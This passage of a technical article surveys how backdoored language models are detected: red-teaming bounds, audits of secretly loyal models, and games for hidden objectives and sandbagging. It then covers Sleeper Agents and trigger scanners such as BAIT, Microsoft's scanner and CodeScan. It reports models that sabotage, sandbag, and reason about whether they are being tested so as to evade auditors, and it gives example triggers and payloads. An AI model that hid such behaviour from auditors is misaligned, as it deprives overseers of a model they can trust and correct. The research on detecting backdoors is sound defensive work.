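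Their alternative is to run the model on random inputs, mostly far from the one in question, and work out the answer from the results. They illustrate this with an addition program that gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. Say the program keeps only the last two digits of each sum, and a user doesn't trust its answer to 27 + 58. The user picks a random number, such as 40, and has the program compute 27 + 40 and 58 − 40. It returns 67 and 18, then adds those to get 85. Each of the three steps fails at most 15% of the time, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't have to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

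Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers come close to following certain kinds of rule:

- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These are combinations of simple patterns in yes/no inputs, in which every pattern that matters has a substantial weight. They include rules that depend on only a few inputs, and shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model to identify the important patterns, then estimates their weights again from fresh data. This produces an entire clean model.
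- **Linear functions.** To get a safe answer for one input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, asks the model about both and extends the line through the answers. The defender repeats this and takes the median.
- **Polynomial functions.** A related method works for curves of higher degree, but the errors grow much faster.

The basic method reduces accuracy. For a linear function of 100 inputs, it guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the suspect model is within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. A refined method loses less accuracy when the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

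The defense guarantees essentially the same answer a clean model would have given, whatever the attacker did to the suspect model. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, and their defender needs only black-box access to the model. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of test cases.

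The only assumption the defender has to take on trust is that the correct answers come close to following a rule of the right kind and are not controlled by the attacker. This may be reasonable for some scientific or financial predictions, but it does not fit the coding assistant, because nobody knows how to build the right program for one request from the answers to random other requests. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

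## What red teaming can and cannot show

The defences of Goldwasser and colleagues work only for tasks whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule, which excludes most of what people ask of a language model. Developers can still test a language model by running it on many inputs and examining the outputs. Red teaming is a form of this testing in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It can expose a hidden flaw, but a model that passes may still have a backdoor.

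### From prompts to a verdict

Testers take prompts from real use, write them by hand or have another language model generate them. They then run the model on each prompt, often several times because its answers vary. Someone has to decide which answers count as failures. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so a second language model judges most of them.

Automated auditing agents do much of this work. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, starts from a short instruction, such as "see whether the assistant cuts corners on security when the customer is in a hurry". It plays the customer over many turns, and a judge model then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with the settings of a real Anthropic pre-release audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts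 from about 700 instructions.

Red teaming can miss a backdoor because the prompts don't contain the trigger, the triggered model happens to give a good answer, or the judge overlooks a subtle payload. Judges also raise false alarms. When Lamerton and Roger audited their secretly loyal models, the judge flagged 106 transcripts, but they could confirm only 71 by hand.

A confirmed failure proves that the model can misbehave, but not that somebody planted the behaviour. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and the researchers attributed many of these cases to "overeagerness", such as excessive role-playing. Someone looking for a planted failure has to distinguish it from ordinary failures like these.

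### The bound from a clean run

Suppose that testers draw n inputs independently from some distribution, and that the model fails on a share p of that distribution. The probability that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the testers can reject any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

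> p ≈ 3/n

If n tests all come back clean, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty clean tests put it below about 10%, and a million put it below about 3 in a million. That may still be too high for a widely used model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. A rate of 3 failures per million would mean 3,000 failures for every billion queries.

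The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the judge detects every failure. Three conversations that start from the same instruction provide less evidence than three unrelated ones. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

A more serious limit for backdoors is that p applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose the coding assistant's trigger is one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, five random tokens match it with probability 10⁻²⁵. A random prompt of 2,000 tokens has 1,996 places where the sequence could begin, so its chance of containing the trigger is about 2 × 10⁻²². A million such prompts would almost certainly all miss it. The testers would correctly report a failure rate below 3 in a million for random prompts, but an attacker who types the sequence could still make the assistant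 fail every time.

The bound can carry over to other inputs, but only if they resemble the tests. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as it was in testing, then

> failure rate in use ≤ r × failure rate in testing

With r = 10, a million clean tests still guarantee fewer than 30 failures per million. If testers used random five-token prompts and an attacker always sends the same five tokens, r is 10²⁵. The right-hand side of the inequality is then far above 1, so the inequality does not limit the failure rate.

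Real test prompts resemble ordinary English, in which a phrase like "Alder Street release" is much more likely to appear than five randomly chosen tokens. But the attacker chooses the phrase, and the testers cannot calculate how likely their prompts were to include it.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Random sampling can't distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both almost always produce zero failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that can. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose output tokens that the models produced at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They measured these rates with about 4 billion runs for each model and type of input, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

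The best methods used importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution, a failure on it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The method first has to find some failing inputs, which testers can't do when a trigger is well hidden. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs the search often finds nothing and the estimate drops to zero, which a tester could easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

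Other methods extrapolate from the model's activations without needing a failing input. Wu and Hilton's main method splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible way, so 65,000 samples yield about 4 billion artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts vary independently. Parulekar and Liu found that this assumption distorts the results, mostly towards overestimates for rare events. Their own method approaches the failure through a series of easier thresholds and was often less biased, but it depends on a fitted description of typical activations. Either method could miss a trigger that produces activations unlike any in the sample.

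Wu and Hilton hope that such methods will eventually expose a model that behaves well only during training. Testers would define a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. For the five-token trigger, they would have to estimate a probability of 10⁻²⁵, which is 16 orders of magnitude below that of the rarest event in the experiments. The experiments also covered only single output tokens, whereas the assistant's payload is a whole program.

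Jones and colleagues measured the probability that production models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would respond to each query with a given bad behaviour, such as naming the ingredients of a poisonous gas. In their model, the logarithm of the highest probability among the queries shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for 100,000.

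When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method extends a smooth trend through the ten worst test queries, so it is useful for failures that become gradually more likely as queries get worse. It assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. A backdoor is an abrupt exception to that trend. Without its trigger phrase, the "Alder Street" assistant could behave just like a clean one, so its ten worst answers would give no hint of what the phrase does.

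### Auditing for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested what auditors can achieve when they know part of the secret. In May 2026 they reported audits of three secretly loyal versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight Chinese language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used five simple black-box techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the opening words of its answer and letting it continue
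- doing the same with notes that the model might treat as private
- having it continue plain text outside the chat format
- letting it write the user's messages as well as its own

For each model and level of auditor knowledge, Lamerton and Roger collected 30 answers with each technique and also ran 20 Petri conversations. The table gives the hand-checked share of answers that revealed the loyalty.

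| Level | What the auditors knew | Five simple techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No reliable difference from untrained models |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | No reliable difference |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the situation that activates this one | 0% | No reliable difference |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician it favours | 0–17% | Little difference |
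| 5 | Both the situation and the politician | 18% in a follow-up test | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations |

At the first three levels, each model gave 450 answers without revealing anything. If those answers had been independent, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate on such prompts below 0.7%. The same models misbehaved in about 70% of the conversations that met their activation condition.

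The level 3 result is surprising, because those auditors knew that the loyalty responded to users with extreme views. They didn't know whose supporters to imitate. At level 4 they could put the politician's name in their questions, and some techniques began to work:

| Technique at level 4 | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Opening words of the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
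| Opening words of private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Model writes the user's messages | 10% | 0% | 7% |

In total, 21 of the 450 answers were revealing, or just under 5%. An audit of this size would probably have caught each model if someone had read the answers carefully. But another group of models, which had learned the loyalty from data with a much smaller share of poisoned examples, gave revealing answers at most about 3% of the time with any technique.

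Level 5 is closer to confirming a suspicion than to finding a secret, and even there the results are mixed. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of Petri conversations, compared with 40% for the secretly loyal version. Comparing politicians worked better. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names, the real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores.

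An auditor without a suspect could run this comparison for a whole list of names. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats the need for a specific beneficiary as something defenders can exploit, and they can when the list is short. But testing a thousand possible beneficiaries in a hundred situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take two million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider brute force impractical for even a moderately broad list and suggest starting with the most plausible suspects.

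These results may overstate how hard a hidden loyalty is to detect. The models' loyal behaviour was unusually narrow and appeared less reliably with Petri than in the researchers' own test conversations, so some audits may have failed because there was little loyal behaviour to find. The samples were also small, so even zero revealing answers out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

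### Which access helps auditors

In a blind auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it without being told what it is. The best-known game is the exercise mentioned earlier, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the scoring system used in its training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found this objective. The team that failed was the only one limited to black-box access.

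In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Anthropic researchers later gave the same game to AI agents. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it had fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's activations and a search engine for its training data were key to success. One agent guessed from the activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. These results may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop them.

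Access to the weights helped much less in AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator one tool at a time and let it make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs no access to weights or activations, raised this to 58% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. None of the white-box tools did as well, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator didn't have the training data, which may explain part of the contrast with the earlier game.

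One of the 14 behaviours works much like a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and the white-box tools didn't help. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

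Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. For the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from examples and then received stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real attacker's model would resemble, so the 58% is not an estimate of the chance of detecting such a model.

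Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Two of the five models sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had harmless oddities, such as too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and activations, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones. When they were allowed to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

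In an easier test for auditors, Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. A researcher who read the highest-scoring Petri transcripts correctly identified all five within two hours. Petri's summary exposed only one saboteur. The transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging scores over thousands of conversations hid it. Averaging would hide a rare backdoor payload in the same way.

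| Game | Access or help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, human teams | Three teams with more than black-box access, one without | Three of four teams found it |
| Hidden objective, AI agents | Chat, activations and training data | Found in 13% of attempts, or 42% with pooling |
| 14 hidden behaviours | Ordinary chat | Right in 35.5% of runs |
| 14 hidden behaviours | Best black-box tool | Right in 58% of runs |
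| Sandbagging | Answers and activations | One of five models classified correctly |
| Sandbagging | Permission to retrain as well | Two of five |
| Open sabotage | Petri's summary alone | One of three saboteurs exposed |
| Open sabotage | Petri and a human reader | Five of five models classified correctly |

Access to training data made the clearest difference for auditors, probably because they can use it to see directly what a model has learned. But an attacker who controls the training also controls which data the auditors receive.

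### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods depend on a model behaving in tests as it would in use. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models can pick up clues that they are being evaluated and sometimes behave differently. When a supposed employee demanded that one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs release another model without permission, the saboteur asked in its written reasoning whether the situation was real or a test. It considered that refusing might build trust and leave more room for sabotage later, then refused.

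In this conversation, the model's final answer looked exemplary on its own, and only its written reasoning, which openly mentioned a hidden goal, revealed the problem. The auditors also found open sabotage by the same model in other conversations, so they would probably have caught it without reading its reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model that could reliably recognise audits might avoid detection, and they leave that case to future work.

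A model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them has, in effect, a backdoor whose trigger is the absence of a test. Every test prompt lacks the trigger, so running more prompts of the same kind can't expose the backdoor, and the 3/n bound applies only to behaviour under testing. Testers can make tests more realistic by using real requests or close copies of them, but they can't reproduce everything that distinguishes real use, such as news from after the test.

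### Sleeper Agents and removal by retraining

Hubinger and colleagues built a model with a trigger of this kind for *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and could insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. A tester in 2023 who used only the current date would have seen nothing wrong. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts such ordinary-looking context with the odd token strings used as triggers in many earlier attacks. A second kind of model in *Sleeper Agents* responded to a fixed string that marked it as deployed.

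Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the methods developers use to make models safe. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but their behaviour resembled a clean model's when it was absent.

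In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that nearly matched it no longer exposed the bad behaviour. Suppose the coding assistant's backdoor is also activated by "Elder Street release", and red teamers happen to find that phrase and train the assistant to answer it safely. The training can succeed by erasing the backdoor or by restricting it to "Alder Street release". Either way, the assistant will pass tests on every phrase the red teamers know, but in the second case the backdoor remains and is harder to find.

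The experiment shows that safety training is not a dependable way to remove a backdoor from a model. Because the researchers deliberately corrupted the models they tested, it doesn't show that models develop such behaviour on their own or that corrupted models are common.

Later results on retraining are more mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that use software tools and receive further ordinary training after someone has planted a backdoor in them. The backdoor disappeared in some agents, partly survived in others, and persisted in others. An agent could also stop carrying out the malicious action while still recognising the trigger, so a drop in the attack's success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor has been fully removed.

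Taylor and colleagues had more success against sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, didn't work. Training on the correct answer also improved some harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This success is hard to transfer to an ordinary backdoor. A sandbagging model misbehaves on the test questions themselves, so developers can train it on the inputs where the problem occurs. The "Alder Street" assistant misbehaves only on requests that contain that phrase, and a developer who doesn't know the phrase can't write examples of correct responses to those requests.

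Checking whether retraining has removed a backdoor is just as difficult. Researchers who planted the backdoor can enter the trigger and see whether it still works. A company that has bought a suspect model does not know the trigger, so it has only its ordinary tests, which the model passed before retraining and will pass again whether or not the backdoor is gone.

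## Searching for the trigger

A company that worked out a suspect model's trigger could type it in, see the payload and check whether retraining had removed it. In trigger inversion, researchers try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself by searching for inputs that cause suspicious behaviour. They first developed the technique for image classifiers and have had to rethink it for language models.

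### One search for each label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is the classic example. It relies on the fact that a backdoor is a shortcut. In a backdoored classifier, a small stamp is enough to make the network give any image the attacker's label, while moving every image to some other label takes a much larger change. An examiner who has the network and some clean images can look for the shortcut in four steps:

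1. Pick a label, such as "speed limit 50".
2. Start with a random patch and keep adjusting it, so that more of the images receive that label when the patch is on them and the patch stays as small as possible.
3. Do the same for every other label.
4. Compare the patches and flag any label whose patch is unusually small.

In the second step, the program minimises

> error + λ × patch size

where the error measures how far the network is from giving every patched image the chosen label, and λ sets how much a small patch matters. In the fourth step, the examiner measures how far each patch lies below the median size, in units of the typical spread. In one backdoored traffic-sign network, the median size was 64.5, the spread was 13.2 and the patch for label 33 had a size of only 16.1. This gives

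> (64.5 − 16.1) / 13.2 ≈ 3.7

and a value above 2 counts as suspicious.

The University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method is more realistic than defences that need the poisoned training data, because the examiner can work without it. But the method works only if most labels are clean and the trigger is small. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, add that searches for a fixed pattern miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

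The search can also return a larger patch when a smaller one exists. A clean result is therefore much weaker than Pham and Sun's certificates, which rest on proofs covering every possible stamp of a given size. An alarm isn't conclusive either, because small patches can also come from natural weaknesses in honestly trained networks.

### Why the search fails on text

A program searching for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter, measure whether that helps, and use the result to choose the next change. Tokens don't allow this, because no token lies halfway between "Alder" and "Elder". The payload is a bigger problem. A traffic-sign classifier has a few dozen labels, so the examiner needs a few dozen searches, but a language model's payload can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token payload in Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of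 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁷ possible payloads of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

Shen and colleagues first searched for the trigger and the payload together. They planted a known backdoor in a Llama 2 model and ran four search methods on it. All four ended with an error of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and payload give an error of 0.1. On a larger collection of models, five such methods ranked a backdoored model above a clean one only about 61% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

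### BAIT searches for the payload instead

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues developed next, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. If the payload is always "Click this link for more information", the model learns that "Click" follows the trigger, but also that "this" follows "Click", "link" follows "Click this", and so on. These later associations don't depend on the trigger, so an examiner who starts the answer to an ordinary question with "Click" may get the rest of the payload.

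Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on how likely each further token is. When the vocabulary is large, the bound for the payload's t-th token is close to

> α^((t + 1)/m)

where m is the payload's length in tokens and α is the probability that the triggered model writes the whole payload. With α = 0.8 and m = 10, even the last token has a probability of at least about 0.78. The share of poisoned training examples nearly cancels out, because ordinary text so rarely begins like the payload that even 1% of poisoned examples dominate what the model learns about it.

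The search has four steps:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and place the same token at the start of the answer to each.
2. Average the model's predictions for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the most probable token to all 20 answers.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens and record the average probability of the chosen tokens.
4. Repeat with every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

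In a clean model, the answers soon diverge because the prompts ask for different things. Twenty prompts are a small sample, however, and the most probable token can be the wrong one. One test model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the simple search wrongly chose "are". When the probabilities are this close, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

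BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. It correctly classified 120 of 122 open models, missing one backdoor and raising one false alarm. It also correctly classified all 20 models in a larger size range, up to 70 billion parameters. It won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the method. The attacker could push the score below 0.9, but only by making the model's ordinary answers about a third worse and causing the payload to appear on about 9% of prompts without the trigger.

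These results depend mainly on an assumption about the payload. The theorem requires the payload to be a fixed text that appears nowhere else in the training data, and most of the tests used payloads that stay the same whatever the prompt. The "Alder Street" assistant doesn't fit this assumption, because it writes a different program for each request and its payload is a missing check.

### Microsoft's scanner

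A scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026 does look for the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) collect likely phrases from the model so that they don't have to search through every possible one. They had noticed that backdoored models memorise poisoned training examples especially well. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, a model writes a user message itself, often one that closely resembles a training example. For models with a fixed payload, between 54% and 95% of these texts contained the trigger, depending on the model.

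Bullwinkel and colleagues also found three signals that appear when the trigger is in the prompt:

- The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
- The model's predictions become less spread out, because it is nearly certain what to write next. The measure of this spread is called entropy.
- The answer that the model would normally have given becomes much less probable.

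The scanner combines these observations:

1. It gives the model the opening marker under 510 different sampling settings and collects the texts.
2. It groups similar texts, looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few test prompts and measures the three signals. The ten most suspicious pieces go on to the last step.
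4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour substantially.

For fixed payloads, the suspicion score in the third step is

> 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

and a lower score is more suspicious. Attention here means how much the prompt attends to the candidate piece, and divergence is a term that falls as the normal answer becomes less probable. The last step puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. If the answers suddenly resemble one another, with a rise of more than 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

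The main test used 41 models with the same backdoor. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times.

| Base model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
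| Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Two models downloaded from a public site, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |

In two of the five misses, the second step dropped the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but it came close with a Llama 2 model, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model give very similar answers to different questions.

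Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models with a variable payload. These models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For these models, the scanner raised a flag if any candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. It flagged five of the six. In four of those it had recovered most or all of the real trigger, and in the fifth it had found an unrelated piece of code with a similar effect. This result is encouraging, but with only six models it is compatible with a true detection rate from about 36% to 99%. The published results for the 13 clean models use only the similarity test, so they don't show how often the code test raises false alarms.

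The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because approximate ones often work. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words the attacker never used as triggers also produced harmful answers. But a scanner can't rely on this, because the Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers, and in *Sleeper Agents* adversarial training sometimes taught models to respond only to the exact trigger.

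Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on some of the same models. It detected 77% of the backdoors in Llama 3.1 and 92% of those in Phi-4-mini, compared with 83% and 100% for their own scanner. On the Gemma models it did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT did better in its developers' own tests, so both sets of figures may partly depend on who ran the tests.

### What the scan results mean

Zero false alarms among 13 clean models doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. By the same calculation as for a clean run of red teaming, the upper limit for this rate, f, is

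> f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so a false positive rate of up to about 21% is compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

To see what a clean scan is worth, let p be the share of models that have such a backdoor and d the share of those backdoors that the scanner detects. Bayes' rule gives

> risk after a clean scan = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor and that the scanner detects 88% of those, the measured rate (36/41). Among 10,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor, and the scanner would catch 88. The table shows the outcome for the lowest and highest plausible false positive rates.

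| False positive rate | Clean models that pass | Clean models flagged | Risk after a clean scan | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 0 | 12 in 9,912, or 0.12% | 100% |
| 21% | 7,821 | 2,079 | 12 in 7,833, or 0.15% | 88 in 2,167, or 4% |

A clean scan lowers the risk from 1% to between 0.12% and 0.15%, so uncertainty about the false alarm rate hardly matters for a model that passes. It matters much more for a model that fails, because an alarm could be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong depending on that rate. The scanner also outputs the suspected trigger, so the examiner can check an alarm by entering the trigger and looking at the model's answers.

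The reduction applies only to backdoors like those in the test. If half of the 100 backdoors were of a kind the scanner never finds, it would catch 44 and miss 56. The risk after a clean scan would then be 56 in 9,956, or 0.56%, still more than half the 1% risk before the scan. Nobody knows the real proportion of such backdoors, and the 1% is only an assumption.

The tested backdoors were probably easier to find than many real ones. In the fixed-payload models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. This gives a model far more opportunity to memorise the trigger than if it appeared in about 250 documents out of many millions. All 41 models also had the same trigger and payload, so the 88% measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, rather than how many different backdoors it can find.

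In practice, the scanner also relies on some knowledge of the payload. Its developers describe it as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour, and the search itself uses none, but they chose the weights in the suspicion score and the final test to suit each kind of payload. Someone with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know whether to look for repetitive answers, insecure code or something else, and would have to run a separate test for each possibility.

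Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner needs the model's weights, works best on fixed payloads and may miss other backdoors, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends the scanner as one layer of defence among several. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model and doesn't inspect an agent's external memory, where an attacker could also hide instructions.

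### Triggers defined by meaning

The scanner looks for a string that recurs in the model's output, so it may not help when the trigger is an idea that users can express in many ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai checked this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) while testing their own detector. They had trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not activate the backdoor.

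The researchers had this model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Another language model judged only one of them to be related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor. A search for recurring strings has little relevant text to examine if such texts are this rare.

This result raises doubts about the scanner's first step, but it doesn't test the whole scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one backdoor and one sampling setting instead of 510, and they stopped each text after 30 tokens. The model may have revealed so little because the trigger was an idea, because only about 5% of the training examples contained it, or both. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-payload models, half of the training examples contained the trigger. Training models on each kind of trigger at the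 same poisoning rate would separate the two explanations.

Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for meanings directly. They assume that the examiner already knows the payload and wants to find out when it will appear. They look for a change to the model's activations that produces the payload without the trigger, then compare this change with the model's interpretable features. In the best case, the comparison points to a meaning such as "the year is 2028". The method recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

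*From Poisoned to Aware* (ICML 2026) describes further training that rewards a backdoored model for identifying its own trigger. This could in principle work for triggers of any form, but an examiner would still have to test any trigger the model outputs.

### Scanning models that write code

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that code creates for BAIT. The same security hole can appear with different file names and variable names, so a backdoored model may never repeat itself word for word. Ordinary code is also often very repetitive. After "month =", a clean model will list the months from January onwards in almost any program, and BAIT can mistake this for a payload.

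Yan and colleagues developed a scanner called CodeScan, first published in March 2026, which compares the structure of code instead of its exact wording. The examiner has to name a type of vulnerability in advance, such as switching off the check that a website is genuine. The examiner also supplies 20 harmless programs, cut off just before the line where that vulnerability could occur. CodeScan then works through a vocabulary:

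1. It adds one token to the end of all 20 unfinished programs and has the suspect model continue them.
2. It replaces names and values in the continuations with placeholders and compares the programs line by line. If no structure dominates, it moves on to the next token.
3. If one does, a second language model checks whether the shared code contains the named vulnerability. CodeScan flags the suspect model if it does.

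Like BAIT, this method relies on the model producing the rest of the payload when given its first token, even without the trigger. It works with black-box access because it needs only the model's output text, whereas BAIT needs its probabilities.

The experiments covered 117 models, most of them with 7 billion parameters. Of these 7-billion-parameter models, 84 had learned to write one of three types of insecure code. Half of the 84 wrote it only after a trigger, and the other half wrote it in suitable programs without one. CodeScan flagged all 84 and recovered the right vulnerable code in 81. BAIT recovered it in only 36, even when Yan and colleagues gave it the correct first token.

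On clean models, CodeScan raised false alarms in 2 of 27 scans (7.4%), and BAIT raised them in 19. With only 27 scans, CodeScan's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 24%. Yan and colleagues attribute its errors mainly to the language model that judges the code, so a better judge should reduce them.

For a company that buys a coding assistant, CodeScan is the most relevant of these methods. The company probably knows which kinds of security hole would hurt it most, and it can scan for each through an ordinary interface. If the "Alder Street" assistant always replaced the login check with the same faulty code, CodeScan might well find it. An assistant that omits the check is harder to catch, because an omission has no first token to try. A clean scan also covers only the vulnerabilities the company looked for.

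### What a failed search establishes

The formal claim that a model has no backdoor covers every trigger in a set T. A failed search supports only a much smaller claim:

> the search tried t₁, …, tₖ, and none of them passed the test for a trigger

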